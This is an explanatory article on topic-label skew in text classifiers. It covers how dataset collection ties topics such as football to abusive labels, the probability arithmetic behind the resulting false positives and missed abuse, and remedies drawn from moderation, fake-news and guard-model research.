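# Topic-correlated label skew in text classifiers: causes, errors and remedies

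## What does it mean for labels to be skewed within a topic?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as abusive or acceptable, spam or legitimate, joy or sadness. Online platforms use classifiers to moderate posts, and AI companies use them to screen requests to their systems. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, and it learns patterns that connect the texts to the labels. Some of those patterns have little to do with what the label means. If nearly all the training posts about football are abusive, the classifier can learn to treat football itself as a sign of abuse and flag a harmless match report. This error is caused by topic-label skew, which occurs when the distribution of labels within a topic is far from even, or far from the distribution in the texts the classifier will receive in use.

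### From labelled examples to a decision

A classifier is trained on texts paired with their correct labels. It converts each text into numbers (word counts in simple systems, the internal representation of a pretrained language model such as BERT in more elaborate ones) and uses adjustable weights to combine them into a score. The training procedure computes a loss, which grows as the score moves away from the correct label, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It minimizes the average loss over all N examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the score for text i, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. Every example counts equally in that average, so mistakes that affect only a few texts raise the average only slightly, even if they are consistent.

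The score is usually a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the text has the label. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn that score into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

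### Two thousand posts

The topic of a text is what the text is about. Its label is the judgement the classifier must make. People can be vile about gardening and perfectly civil about football, so knowing the topic does not settle the label. In an invented training set of 2,000 posts, however, the two go together most of the time:

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
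| Gardening | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Each of the four inner cells is a group, meaning all the texts that share one topic and one label. The base rate is the share of texts in a topic that truly carry a given label. In this set, the base rate of abuse is 90% for football and 10% for gardening. "Abusive" is therefore the majority label for football and the minority label for gardening.

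A rule that flags every football post and passes every gardening post uses only the topic, yet it is right on 1,800 posts, or 90%: the 900 abusive football posts and the 900 acceptable gardening posts. Its 200 errors are the 100 acceptable football posts, which it flags, and the 100 abusive gardening posts, which it misses. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, which is zero for this rule. A developer who tested the rule on new posts with the same mix of topics and labels would again see a respectable 90%.

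Real classifiers rarely rely on topic alone, because using insults and threats as cues also lowers the loss. But they can still rely heavily on topic. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used collection of tweets in which words like "football" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in abusive messages. They trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 350 of them (70%). Manual inspection found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were false.

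Changing the threshold is a poor remedy for this. A classifier normally uses one threshold for all topics, so raising it enough to avoid flagging harmless football posts would let through even more abusive gardening posts, whose scores are already too low.

### Why balancing the labels does not help

Label skew within a topic is easy to confuse with class imbalance, a better-known problem in which one label is much rarer than another across the whole dataset. Google's *Datasets*, from the same course, gives the example of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. A model that always predicted "sunflower" would be right 99% of the time but would never find a rose. The usual remedies correct for the overall totals, either by discarding some sunflowers or by giving more weight to each mistake on a rose.

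Those remedies don't help with the 2,000 posts, because 1,000 are abusive and 1,000 are acceptable, leaving no surplus to discard and no rarer label to favour. The problem is how the labels are spread across the topics, which the bottom row of the table doesn't show. This kind of skew is also harder to notice than class imbalance. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) points out that under class imbalance the labels define the groups, whereas groups that combine a label with a correlated attribute require someone to annotate the attribute too. A developer who has stored only texts and labels can check the bottom row in seconds but can't fill in the rest of the table.

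The same pattern appears in real data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted the labels in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Each label accounts for a third of the data, but 76% of pairs are contradictions when the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", compared with 30% when it doesn't. A negation word isn't a topic, but the arithmetic is the same. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.6%. Sampling each label equally often gave 68.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs, as expected when the labels were already balanced.

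Balancing the totals can even do harm. Suppose the invented set had another 1,000 acceptable gardening posts, making 2,000 acceptable posts and 1,000 abusive ones. A developer who balanced the totals by discarding acceptable posts at random would lose about half of them, including about 50 of the 100 acceptable football posts. Football would go from 90% abusive to nearly 95%. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found this effect in bird photographs. Removing photographs of land birds to match the number of water birds also reduced the already small number of land birds pictured over water, and accuracy fell on the group classified least accurately.

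Balancing the labels overall can still help, because many datasets are both imbalanced overall and skewed within topics. One example is CivilComments, a collection of online comments of which about 11% are toxic. Idrissi and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on it from 61.3% to 67.5% by sampling toxic comments more often. Discarding non-toxic comments until the two labels were equally common lowered it to 51.2%, probably in large part because this removed about 208,000 of the 269,000 comments. Worst-group accuracy reached about 72% with either method when they balanced groups defined by both the label and whether the comment mentioned an identity such as gender, race or religion.

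### What researchers call it

The literature has no single name for the fault, and the names it does have overlap without quite matching.

"Topic bias" is the closest term for this skew. Wiegand and colleagues use it to describe a dataset, and their main example is the football tweets. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, extend it to cover both the association between topics and labels in the data and the resulting bias in a classifier trained on that data. In one of their examples, "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral", pride would be the better label, but a classifier may predict sadness if most funeral texts in its training data are labeled that way.

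A label skew in the training data doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation in the data as any case where the share of a label among texts with some attribute differs from its share overall. For the football posts, that is P(abusive | football) = 0.9 against P(abusive) = 0.5. Even the slightest difference counts, including one that reflects how people really write. (Most authors reserve "spurious" for a link that holds in the training data but does not define the label and may fail in use.) Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether trained models relied on the correlations they had found. Of two language models trained on the same sentence pairs, BERT relied on certain cues for "contradiction" that did not affect RoBERTa. A skew is therefore a reason to test whether a classifier relies on it.

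Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) use the term "concept-level spurious correlation" in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* for cases where most training texts featuring a concept carry one label and the model inappropriately relies on that link. In their example, the training reviews about food are mostly positive, and the model labels a complaint about an overdressed Thai steak as positive, although "Thai steak" never occurred in training. The model represents burgers, salsa and steak similarly, so what it learns about some of them carries over to the rest. This is why the paper focuses on concepts, whereas earlier work mostly focused on words. Masking the ten words most closely tied to a concept reduced the bias in most of their tests but did not remove it. Their concepts can be narrower than what most people would call a topic, such as size and colour in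 shoe reviews.

The moderation literature tends to use the term "unintended bias". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) notes that a toxicity classifier should be biased in one sense, because it should score toxic comments higher than others. It calls bias unintended when the classifier performs better on comments about some groups of people than on comments about others. Its experiments narrow this to comments containing particular identity terms, so a topic such as football would fall outside the definition. One of those terms, "gay", appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Other work uses "unintended bias" for more than label skew. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), also includes the prejudices of the people who assign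 the labels.

*AIA²* (2026) uses the term "subgroup imbalance" for uneven patterns within parts of a dataset that its overall size and label counts do not reveal. This is the broadest of the four terms, because the subgroups don't have to be topics or be named in advance.

Papers on worst-group accuracy don't always classify the same dataset the same way. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates spurious correlation from attribute imbalance, where some attributes are much rarer than others, and from class imbalance. The invented set falls under spurious correlation, since its topics and labels are paired unevenly but none of them is rare. *Change is Hard* lists MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, however, while LaBonte and colleagues treat the dataset's negation words as a spurious feature. How each paper defined its groups is therefore a better basis for comparing results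 than what it called the problem.

### Who bears the errors

False positives affect people who say acceptable things about a suspect subject. Early versions of the classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". The pattern persisted nine years later, when *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-ran a test of hate speech detectors. On texts about gay people, Perspective, a widely used scoring service, correctly caught 87 hateful samples but also flagged 508 that were not hateful. One text that the detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Garg and colleagues warn that such errors can lead automated moderation to sideline the groups it is meant to help. Biology students and security researchers are in a similar position when they put legitimate questions to AI systems that have filters in front of them.

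The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to flagged text. Dixon and colleagues note that if a site deletes everything above the threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any subject where the word "gay" comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same bias gets comments containing the word published sooner and delays the others.

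False negatives harm the targets of abuse in places that the classifier treats as safe, like the gardeners in the invented set. These errors are probably harder to discover than false positives, because a person whose post is removed can complain to the platform, while missed abuse gets the same label as acceptable posts. Some evidence comes from tests that change only the target of a sentence. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) did this with four language models used as hate speech classifiers. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women up to 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. For most other combinations of model and target, the study could not distinguish the gap from zero. Such a test can show that changing the target changes a model's answer, but not whether skewed training labels caused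 the difference.

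## How do training sets come to tie a topic to one label?

Topic-label skew usually enters a dataset when people choose which texts to label. Most of these choices are sensible. Abuse is rare, so collectors look for it where they expect to find it. Acceptable text is plentiful, so they take it in bulk from whatever source is available. Either habit can tie a topic to one label, and so can the passage of time. A skew can also accurately reflect how people write about a topic.

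### Searching for rare abuse

Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a developer would have to label about 100,000 randomly drawn posts to get the invented set's 1,000 abusive posts. Hardly anyone does that, and none of the six abuse datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined was a purely random sample. Three started as random samples, to which their creators added posts that were more likely to be abusive, such as those from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the creators started from subjects or search terms they chose themselves.

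Waseem and Hovy (2016) describe in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* how they built the dataset with the football tweets, then the most widely used of the six. They first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they noted a few prolific users and the terms that kept turning up in hateful tweets. They then collected tweets for two months with 17 search terms. One was "MKR", the tag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. The search returned 136,052 tweets, of which they labelled 16,914: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither.

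They expected this method to bring in harmless uses of the same words, and to some extent it did. One acceptable tweet, for example, argued against banning Muslims from entering a country. But they also noticed what they called a sampling effect. Viewers of the cooking show had written many of the sexist tweets, and many of the racist tweets were about Islam or Judaism.

None of the 17 search terms is about football, so the football tweets must have got into the data some other way, probably through a few prolific accounts. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account 99% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on such data partly learns what a few people liked to post about, which here included whether women should commentate on football.

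Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log [P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)], to find those most closely tied to abuse. About 35% of the tweets in their copy of the dataset were abusive, so any word that occurred only in abusive tweets would get the highest possible score, log (1/0.35), whether or not it was insulting. "Commentator" came first, "football" third, "announcer" fourth and "sport" eighth. In a Twitter dataset that started from a random sample, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

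They had become suspicious because the classifier scored surprisingly well on the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. The rest relied on stereotypes, sarcasm and other devices that should be hard to detect. Yet the classifier's F1 score was 80.5, compared with 71.8 and 70.4 on the two other datasets whose creators had picked the subjects. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abusive texts that the classifier catches, and is averaged here over the two labels.

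They then deleted 25 topic words, such as "football" and "announcer", picked by hand from the 100 words most strongly associated with the abusive label. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3, because those terms also predicted the labels. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with acceptable ones. Removing informative words lowers any classifier's score, but these 25 words had nothing to do with abuse. The fall probably understates the problem, because the cut-off at 100 was arbitrary and other topic words remained.

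Training on one dataset and testing on another lowered scores far more. Two of the datasets that had started from random samples, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, transferred well, and a classifier trained on either scored about 85 on the other. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets, and classifiers trained on those five scored between 59 and 65 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Topic can't explain all of this, because Waseem and Hovy labelled racism and sexism while some of the other datasets covered rudeness in general, and datasets with different definitions of abuse will transfer badly whatever their topics.

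Two other datasets had skews like the football one. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words that best predicted abuse, because abusive posts repeated the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of that dataset's 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In the other, built from Facebook pages on contentious subjects, common Arabic first names were correlated with the abusive label.

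### Does the search method deserve the blame?

The six datasets differed both in where their texts came from and in how people had sampled them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these two factors by sampling the same pool of comments in different ways. They used two pools, one of about 313,000 Wikipedia discussion comments and one of 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. From each, they took three random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of 20,000 posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They trained and tested a classifier within each sample.

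| Pool | Sample | Share abusive | F1 on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples from both pools, as Wiegand and colleagues would have predicted. But the two random samples differed by 32 points, more than twice the largest gap between sampling methods. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy.

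Razo and Kübler's finding is a fair correction to the idea that sampling explains why some datasets are harder than others, but it tells us much less about topic-label skew. They always tested on posts from the same sample as the training posts, so a classifier that relied on topic would have met the same topics with the same labels and lost no accuracy. The football error appeared only when Wiegand and colleagues tested their classifier on tweets from outside the dataset.

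The topic samples were also barely skewed. At most 9.3% of their posts were abusive, so words like "immigration" mostly appeared in acceptable comments, unlike "football" in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The difference probably comes from which posts each search left out. Razo and Kübler took posts containing a topic word from a large existing pool that included civil posts. Waseem and Hovy chose terms they had already seen in hateful tweets, and many of the tweets they collected came from a few hateful accounts. Keyword search therefore does not always tie a topic to a label, but it does when it collects the abusive posts on a subject and misses most of the ordinary ones.

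### Acceptable examples from too few subjects

A topic can also become tied to the acceptable class. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them toxic. They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they tend to share, without using labels. It produced 20 topics, which they sorted by reading the ten most typical words of each. Eleven topics were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, citing sources, deleting articles and clearing copyright. They held 58% of the normal comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. In one of them, with typical words such as "page", "edit" and "article", just 0.4% of 10,471 comments were toxic. When the researchers applied the same model to ordinary tweets, only 21% fell under the eleven topics.

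A classifier can learn from such data that talk of edits and citations means a comment is normal. This causes errors on texts from places where nobody discusses edits and citations. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained classifiers on one category of topics at a time, holding the number of toxic and normal comments fixed, and tested them on tweets. The classifiers trained only on comments about Wikipedia's business caught more of the abusive tweets than the others did, but they also flagged many more of the ordinary ones, because they treated text unlike an editing discussion as toxic.

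The repair they tried was to delete the normal comments about Wikipedia's business from the full training set. Accuracy then rose on every kind of tweet they tested:

| Tweets | Full training set | Without normal comments on Wikipedia's business |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% |

These are small gains, but they came without a loss on the other side. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko merely changed the ratio of toxic to normal comments, the classifier caught more abuse only by flagging more ordinary tweets. They also tried deleting every comment on the eleven topics, toxic ones included, which a developer could do before paying anyone to label. That removed 54% of the data and left F1 on Wikipedia comments unchanged at 0.89, although accuracy on racist tweets slipped to 32%. A classifier that still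 misses 70% of sexist tweets has a bigger problem than topic, probably that the Wikipedia labels were about hostile and disrespectful comments in general. (Comments from the same source also had the skew in identity terms that Dixon and colleagues found.)

Developers of guard models, the classifiers that screen requests to AI systems or the systems' answers, still assemble training data in a way that can tie a topic to one label. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) takes all 13,000 of its harmful training prompts from Anthropic's red-team dataset, a collection of attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model. It takes all 13,000 benign ones from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests for facts, stories, code and advice. The classes are equal in size, but the label matches the source exactly. If the red-teamers often asked about weapons and the AlpacaEval prompts seldom mention them, nearly every training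 prompt about weapons is harmful. The benign test prompts also come from AlpacaEval, so the test would contain few innocent questions about weapons on which the classifier could err. *SafeThinker* (2026) also uses different sources for the two labels, with 6,000 benign examples from two general collections of instructions and conversations and 4,950 harmful ones from a collection of harmful queries.

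Recent audits of this kind of data have tended to count phrasings and tasks, so they don't show how labels are distributed within each topic. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that the five words or symbols most tied to the "safe" label in the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", because safe prompts tended to be questions and harmful ones commands. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts in the same collection, all labelled unharmful.

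*Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that unsafe conversations were rare in Tulu and SmolTalk, two collections of conversations for training chat models, and were not concentrated in any category of task. However, a task such as creative writing can cover any subject, so the unsafe conversations could still be concentrated in certain subjects.

### Skew that changes with the news

A dataset can match the world on the day its collectors finish it and still be badly skewed a year later. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, showed this with news items from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They counted how many of the items that named a given person, place or company were fake, first for 2010 to 2017 and then for 2018. Some of their counts were:

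| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 items | 67% of 144 items |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 items | 89% of 95 items |
| Apple | 62% of 66 items | 74% of 86 items |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 items | 8% of 51 items |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 items | 27% of 59 items |

A detector trained on the earlier items could learn to treat Trump's name as a sign that an item is true, and in 2018 that would have been wrong two times out of three. Some of the early counts are very small. Three per cent of 29 items is one fake item, and eight items about Messi are weak evidence. The reversals for Hong Kong and Nanjing are better supported. These reversals aren't visible in the totals, because the share of fake items in the whole dataset only fell from 25% to 20%.

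Zhu and colleagues tried to stop detectors from relying on names. They trained two models side by side. One was an ordinary detector that read the whole item and gave a score r_P. The other saw only the names in the item and gave a score r_E. During training they combined the two:

ŷ = σ(α·r_P + (1 − α)·r_E)

Here ŷ is the predicted probability that the item is fake, σ turns a score into a probability, and α sets the balance between the models (0.8 worked best). An extra term in the loss trained the names-only model to predict the label by itself. When the names in an item already point to the right answer, the combined prediction is close to correct and the loss is small, so it would fall little further if the detector learned the names too. The loss falls more when the detector learns things that names can't predict, such as writing style. After training, Zhu and colleagues threw the names-only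 model away and used σ(r_P).

Zhu and colleagues applied this to five detectors, training on items up to 2017 and testing on items from 2018. On Weibo, F1 averaged over the two labels rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points, from starting values of 71 to 76. On GossipCop, an English collection of celebrity news, it rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They suspect that the English gains were smaller because the articles were about five times as long and offered more evidence besides names. They also tested the detectors on ten months of items from their own fake-news detection system in 2021, where real items outnumbered fake ones by 40 to 1. F1 improved by 0.6% to 2.6% relative to each original detector. They could not publish the absolute scores for business reasons, but they deployed the best version.

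The effect is consistent in direction but modest in size, which is a little surprising given how sharply some of the names switched from one label to the other. Perhaps most items contain enough other evidence, or the detector still picks up some of the skew through words that often appear with the names. The method also randomly deleted or masked some words and names during training, which may account for part of the gain.

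Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, found the same kind of skew in English. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake items. In posts about COVID-19 from a later dataset, the figure for "donald trump" was 98%. They replaced each person's name with the office or occupation the person held at the time, so both men became "President of the United States". A detector trained on the older headlines then classified 69% of the COVID-19 posts correctly, up from 53%. Deleting all names of people, places and organizations achieved 66%, so most of the improvement came from hiding the names.

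Results on other datasets were less consistent. The same detector's score fell from 66% to 59% on celebrity news when Murayama and colleagues replaced the names. Their datasets also differ in subject and format as well as date, so it is hard to say how much of any change is due to time. If fake stories tend to be about whoever is president, replacing names with offices preserves the link between the presidency and the fake label. The detector then applies that link to the next president, which helps for as long as the pattern lasts.

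### When the difference is real

Some subjects attract more abuse than others. Razo and Kübler drew samples of Civil Comments posts containing the word "Trump", and 13.6% of those were abusive, against 8.1% of posts drawn at random from the same pool. Nobody had picked the Trump posts for being abusive, so the gap is probably a true difference in base rates on that site at that time. Which subjects attract more abuse also depends on the site. On Wikipedia, the subjects that Razo and Kübler had chosen because they were known to incite abuse were less abusive than average.

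If a topic's texts really do carry one label more often than other texts, a training set that reproduces this difference has no sampling fault, and removing the difference would teach the classifier something false about the texts it will receive. A developer can't tell from the training set alone whether the difference is real. If 900 of 1,000 football posts are abusive, the cause could be that most football posts are abusive or that the posts were collected with a search term that picked out abusive ones. To find out which, the developer needs a random sample of texts from actual use.

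The sample has to come from everything the classifier will screen, before any keyword search or existing filter has narrowed it. People then record the topic and label of each text, and the developer compares each label's share within each topic with the corresponding share in the training data. If a topic is rare, the developer can save labour by first picking out all the posts about it and then labelling a random selection of those. If a developer labels 400 random football posts from the platform and finds 20 abusive ones, the base rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points, and the 90% in the training set results from how the data was collected. If 360 of the 400 had been abusive, the training set would have matched the platform's rate for football posts.

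Wiegand and colleagues inspected new tweets about football and sport to test the classifier, but the tweets also shed light on the training data. So few of them were abusive that the near-total link between football and abuse in the training data could not have come from how football fans generally tweet.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a whole platform, using a labelled random sample of tweets from one day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The prevalence of hate speech varied substantially between languages and regions, and detectors did far worse on this sample than on academic test sets. The same design would work for a breakdown by topic instead of language.

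A mismatch between the sample and the training set indicates a problem but not its cause, which the collection records usually help to identify. If the abusive football posts trace back to a few search terms or accounts, the search is the likely cause. If the sample is full of acceptable subjects that the training set hardly covers, the acceptable class was too narrow. Changes over time are harder to detect. A random sample of Weibo items from 2017 would have confirmed that stories naming Trump were mostly true, and the developer would have had to sample again in 2018 to find that this no longer held.

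Random sampling also can't catch labellers who judge a text by its topic. Under one of Waseem and Hovy's labelling rules, an ambiguous tweet counted as offensive if it contained an offensive screen name and was on a suspect topic. They labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, and the outside annotator who reviewed their work disagreed. Automatic labellers can show the same bias. The safety labels in *Fixing It in Post* came from Llama Guard, a guard model made by Meta, which marked a harmless conversation about a casino game as a non-violent crime because of its association with gambling. If the same labellers or model label the random sample, their bias will appear in both sets of figures, and the skew will look like a real difference in base rates. A second group of labellers who work from the label's definition and can't see the first group's judgements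 gives a better check.

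## How does the skew turn into wrong answers?

Text classifiers usually minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct label. Average log loss is lowest when every score equals the label's true probability in the training data. If 90% of the football posts in that data are abusive, a football post is probably abusive judging by its topic alone, and an accurate score has to reflect that. The skew therefore causes errors even in a classifier that has learned its training data perfectly, and the size of those errors can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

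### What the topic adds to the score

Let t be the topic of a post and x everything else in it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the post is abusive are

P(abusive | x, t) / P(acceptable | x, t) = [P(abusive | t) / P(acceptable | t)] × [P(x | abusive, t) / P(x | acceptable, t)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of abuse = ln [P(abusive | t) / P(acceptable | t)] + ln [P(x | abusive, t) / P(x | acceptable, t)]

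The log-odds are zero when both labels are equally likely and positive when abuse is more likely. One of the two terms on the right comes from the topic's base rate. The other, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the rest of the text would occur in an abusive post on that topic than in an acceptable one.

For football, the base rate contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of abuse. For gardening it contributes −2.2. If a football post's other wording is five times as common in acceptable posts as in abusive ones, its odds of abuse are 9 × 1/5 = 1.8, a probability of 64%, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. A gardening post with the same wording has odds of 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, a probability of about 2%.

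Logistic regression on word counts, a simple classifier, computes the log-odds by adding one weight for each word in the text, so the extra 2.2 from the topic ends up in the weights of topic words. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained such a model on sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" received a large positive weight, while "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, received a more negative weight than "failure".

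Neural networks have no single weight for a word, but training can change how they represent it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a set of online comments until every comment containing "people" was toxic, then trained the language model RoBERTa on the remaining comments. Before training, the words that the model represented most like "people" included "women", "things" and "citizens". Afterwards they included "idiots", "stupidity" and "coward". The representation of "movie" changed in the same way when the word appeared only in negative product reviews, but "film", initially close to it, kept its meaning. The filter had left "film" in both positive and negative reviews, which may be why the link with negative reviews did not spread to it, whereas a link did spread between foods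 in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

The effect on answers can be large. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on film reviews after inserting Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. The classifier labelled 75.9% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Adding the name that matched each review's label raised accuracy to 87.0%, and adding the other name lowered it to 57.4%.

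The log-likelihood ratio also depends on the topic. "Attack" and "shoot" are ordinary words in a match report but more worrying in a post about a neighbour. To learn which violent words are harmless in football, a classifier needs acceptable football posts, and the invented training set has only 100 of them. The skew can therefore distort both terms. The calculations below leave out this second source of error by assuming that the classifier gets the log-likelihood ratio exactly right.

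### Error rates in the football example

Suppose a single evidence score s summarizes everything in a post except its topic. On both topics, the scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean +1 for abusive posts and −1 for acceptable ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then (s + 1)²/2 − (s − 1)²/2 = 2s, and the log-odds of abuse for a football post are 2s + 2.2. These log-odds are zero at s = −1.10, so the classifier flags every football post that scores above −1.10.

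The average acceptable football post scores −1, which is above the threshold for flagging. The classifier therefore flags 54% of acceptable football posts and misses only 1.8% of abusive ones. With an even base rate, the threshold would be 0 and both error rates would be 16%.

On 1,000 new football posts with the training mix, the classifier makes about 70 errors. It flags 54 of the 100 acceptable posts and misses 16 of the 900 abusive ones. If it ignored the topic and used a threshold of 0, it would make about 159 errors, so using the topic more than halves the total errors on such posts.

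Now suppose the developer collected the training posts with a search that favoured abuse, and only 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive. Of 1,000 football posts, 950 are acceptable, and the classifier wrongly flags about 512 of those 950. The right threshold for a 5% base rate is ln(0.95/0.05)/2, or about 1.47.

| Threshold chosen for | Acceptable posts flagged | Abusive posts missed | Correct if 90% are abusive | Correct if 5% are abusive |
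|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% abusive (−1.10) | 54% | 1.8% | 93% | 49% |
| 50% abusive (0) | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 5% abusive (1.47) | 0.7% | 68% | 39% | 96% |

Even the correct threshold lets through two thirds of the abuse. It is right 96% of the time, but flagging nothing would be right 95% of the time. When a label is rare and the evidence is only moderately good, a classifier makes few errors by rarely assigning that label.

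The invented classifier with the wrong threshold flags 56% of the posts on a topic where 5% are abusive. In the real test on football tweets, the classifier flagged 70%.

### Missed abuse in gardening

The skew has the opposite effect on gardening posts. The log-odds of abuse are 2s − 2.2, so the classifier flags a post only if it scores above +1.10, and the average abusive post scores +1. The classifier misses 54% of abusive gardening posts and flags 1.8% of acceptable ones. A threat sent to a gardener is about 30 times as likely to stay up as an equally explicit threat sent to a football fan.

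The classifier is right on 93% of posts across both topics, but on only 46% of the 200 posts that carry their topic's minority label. Real classifiers can show a similar gap. A BERT model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on the CivilComments data reached 92.6% accuracy overall and 59.0% in its worst group. Each group combined a label with one of eight identities mentioned in the comment. RoBERTa resisted several of the cues that misled BERT on sentence pairs, but its worst-group accuracy here was lower, at 55.7%. Better pretraining evidently doesn't remove this kind of link by itself.

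A classifier misses a larger share of a topic's toxic comments when they are rarer. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found a Wikipedia topic in which only 0.4% of comments were toxic, which gives log-odds of about −5.5. With the evidence scores from the invented example, the threshold for this topic would be 2.76, and a classifier would miss 96% of the toxic comments.

The same arithmetic probably explains a gap reported in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019), where a classifier predicted people's occupations from their online biographies. Here, gender corresponds to the topic and occupation to the label. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it got right. Across occupations, the gap between the genders correlated strongly with the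 gender imbalance (0.85 for the simplest classifier tested).

They also simulated what happens if the people a classifier correctly recognizes become the next pool of candidates. The underrepresented gender's share shrank from round to round. A moderation system could drift the same way if its developer trained each new version on the abuse that the previous version had caught. Abusive gardening posts would be missing from the new training set, so gardening would be even more strongly correlated with harmless posts than before.

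### Amplification when the other evidence is weak

About 90% of the football posts are abusive, but with the threshold at −1.10 the classifier flags 94% of all football posts. Researchers use the term bias amplification for when a model gives a group some label more often than the data justifies. Its strength depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about the label.

Suppose the abuse on the platform consists of sarcasm and stereotypes, so the evidence is weaker and the mean scores are +0.5 for abusive posts and −0.5 for acceptable ones. The log-likelihood ratio is now s instead of 2s, and only a score below −2.2 outweighs the base rate. The classifier flags nearly all the abusive football posts and 96% of the acceptable ones, or about 99% of all football posts. It is right on 90.1% of them, compared with 90% for a rule that flags every football post.

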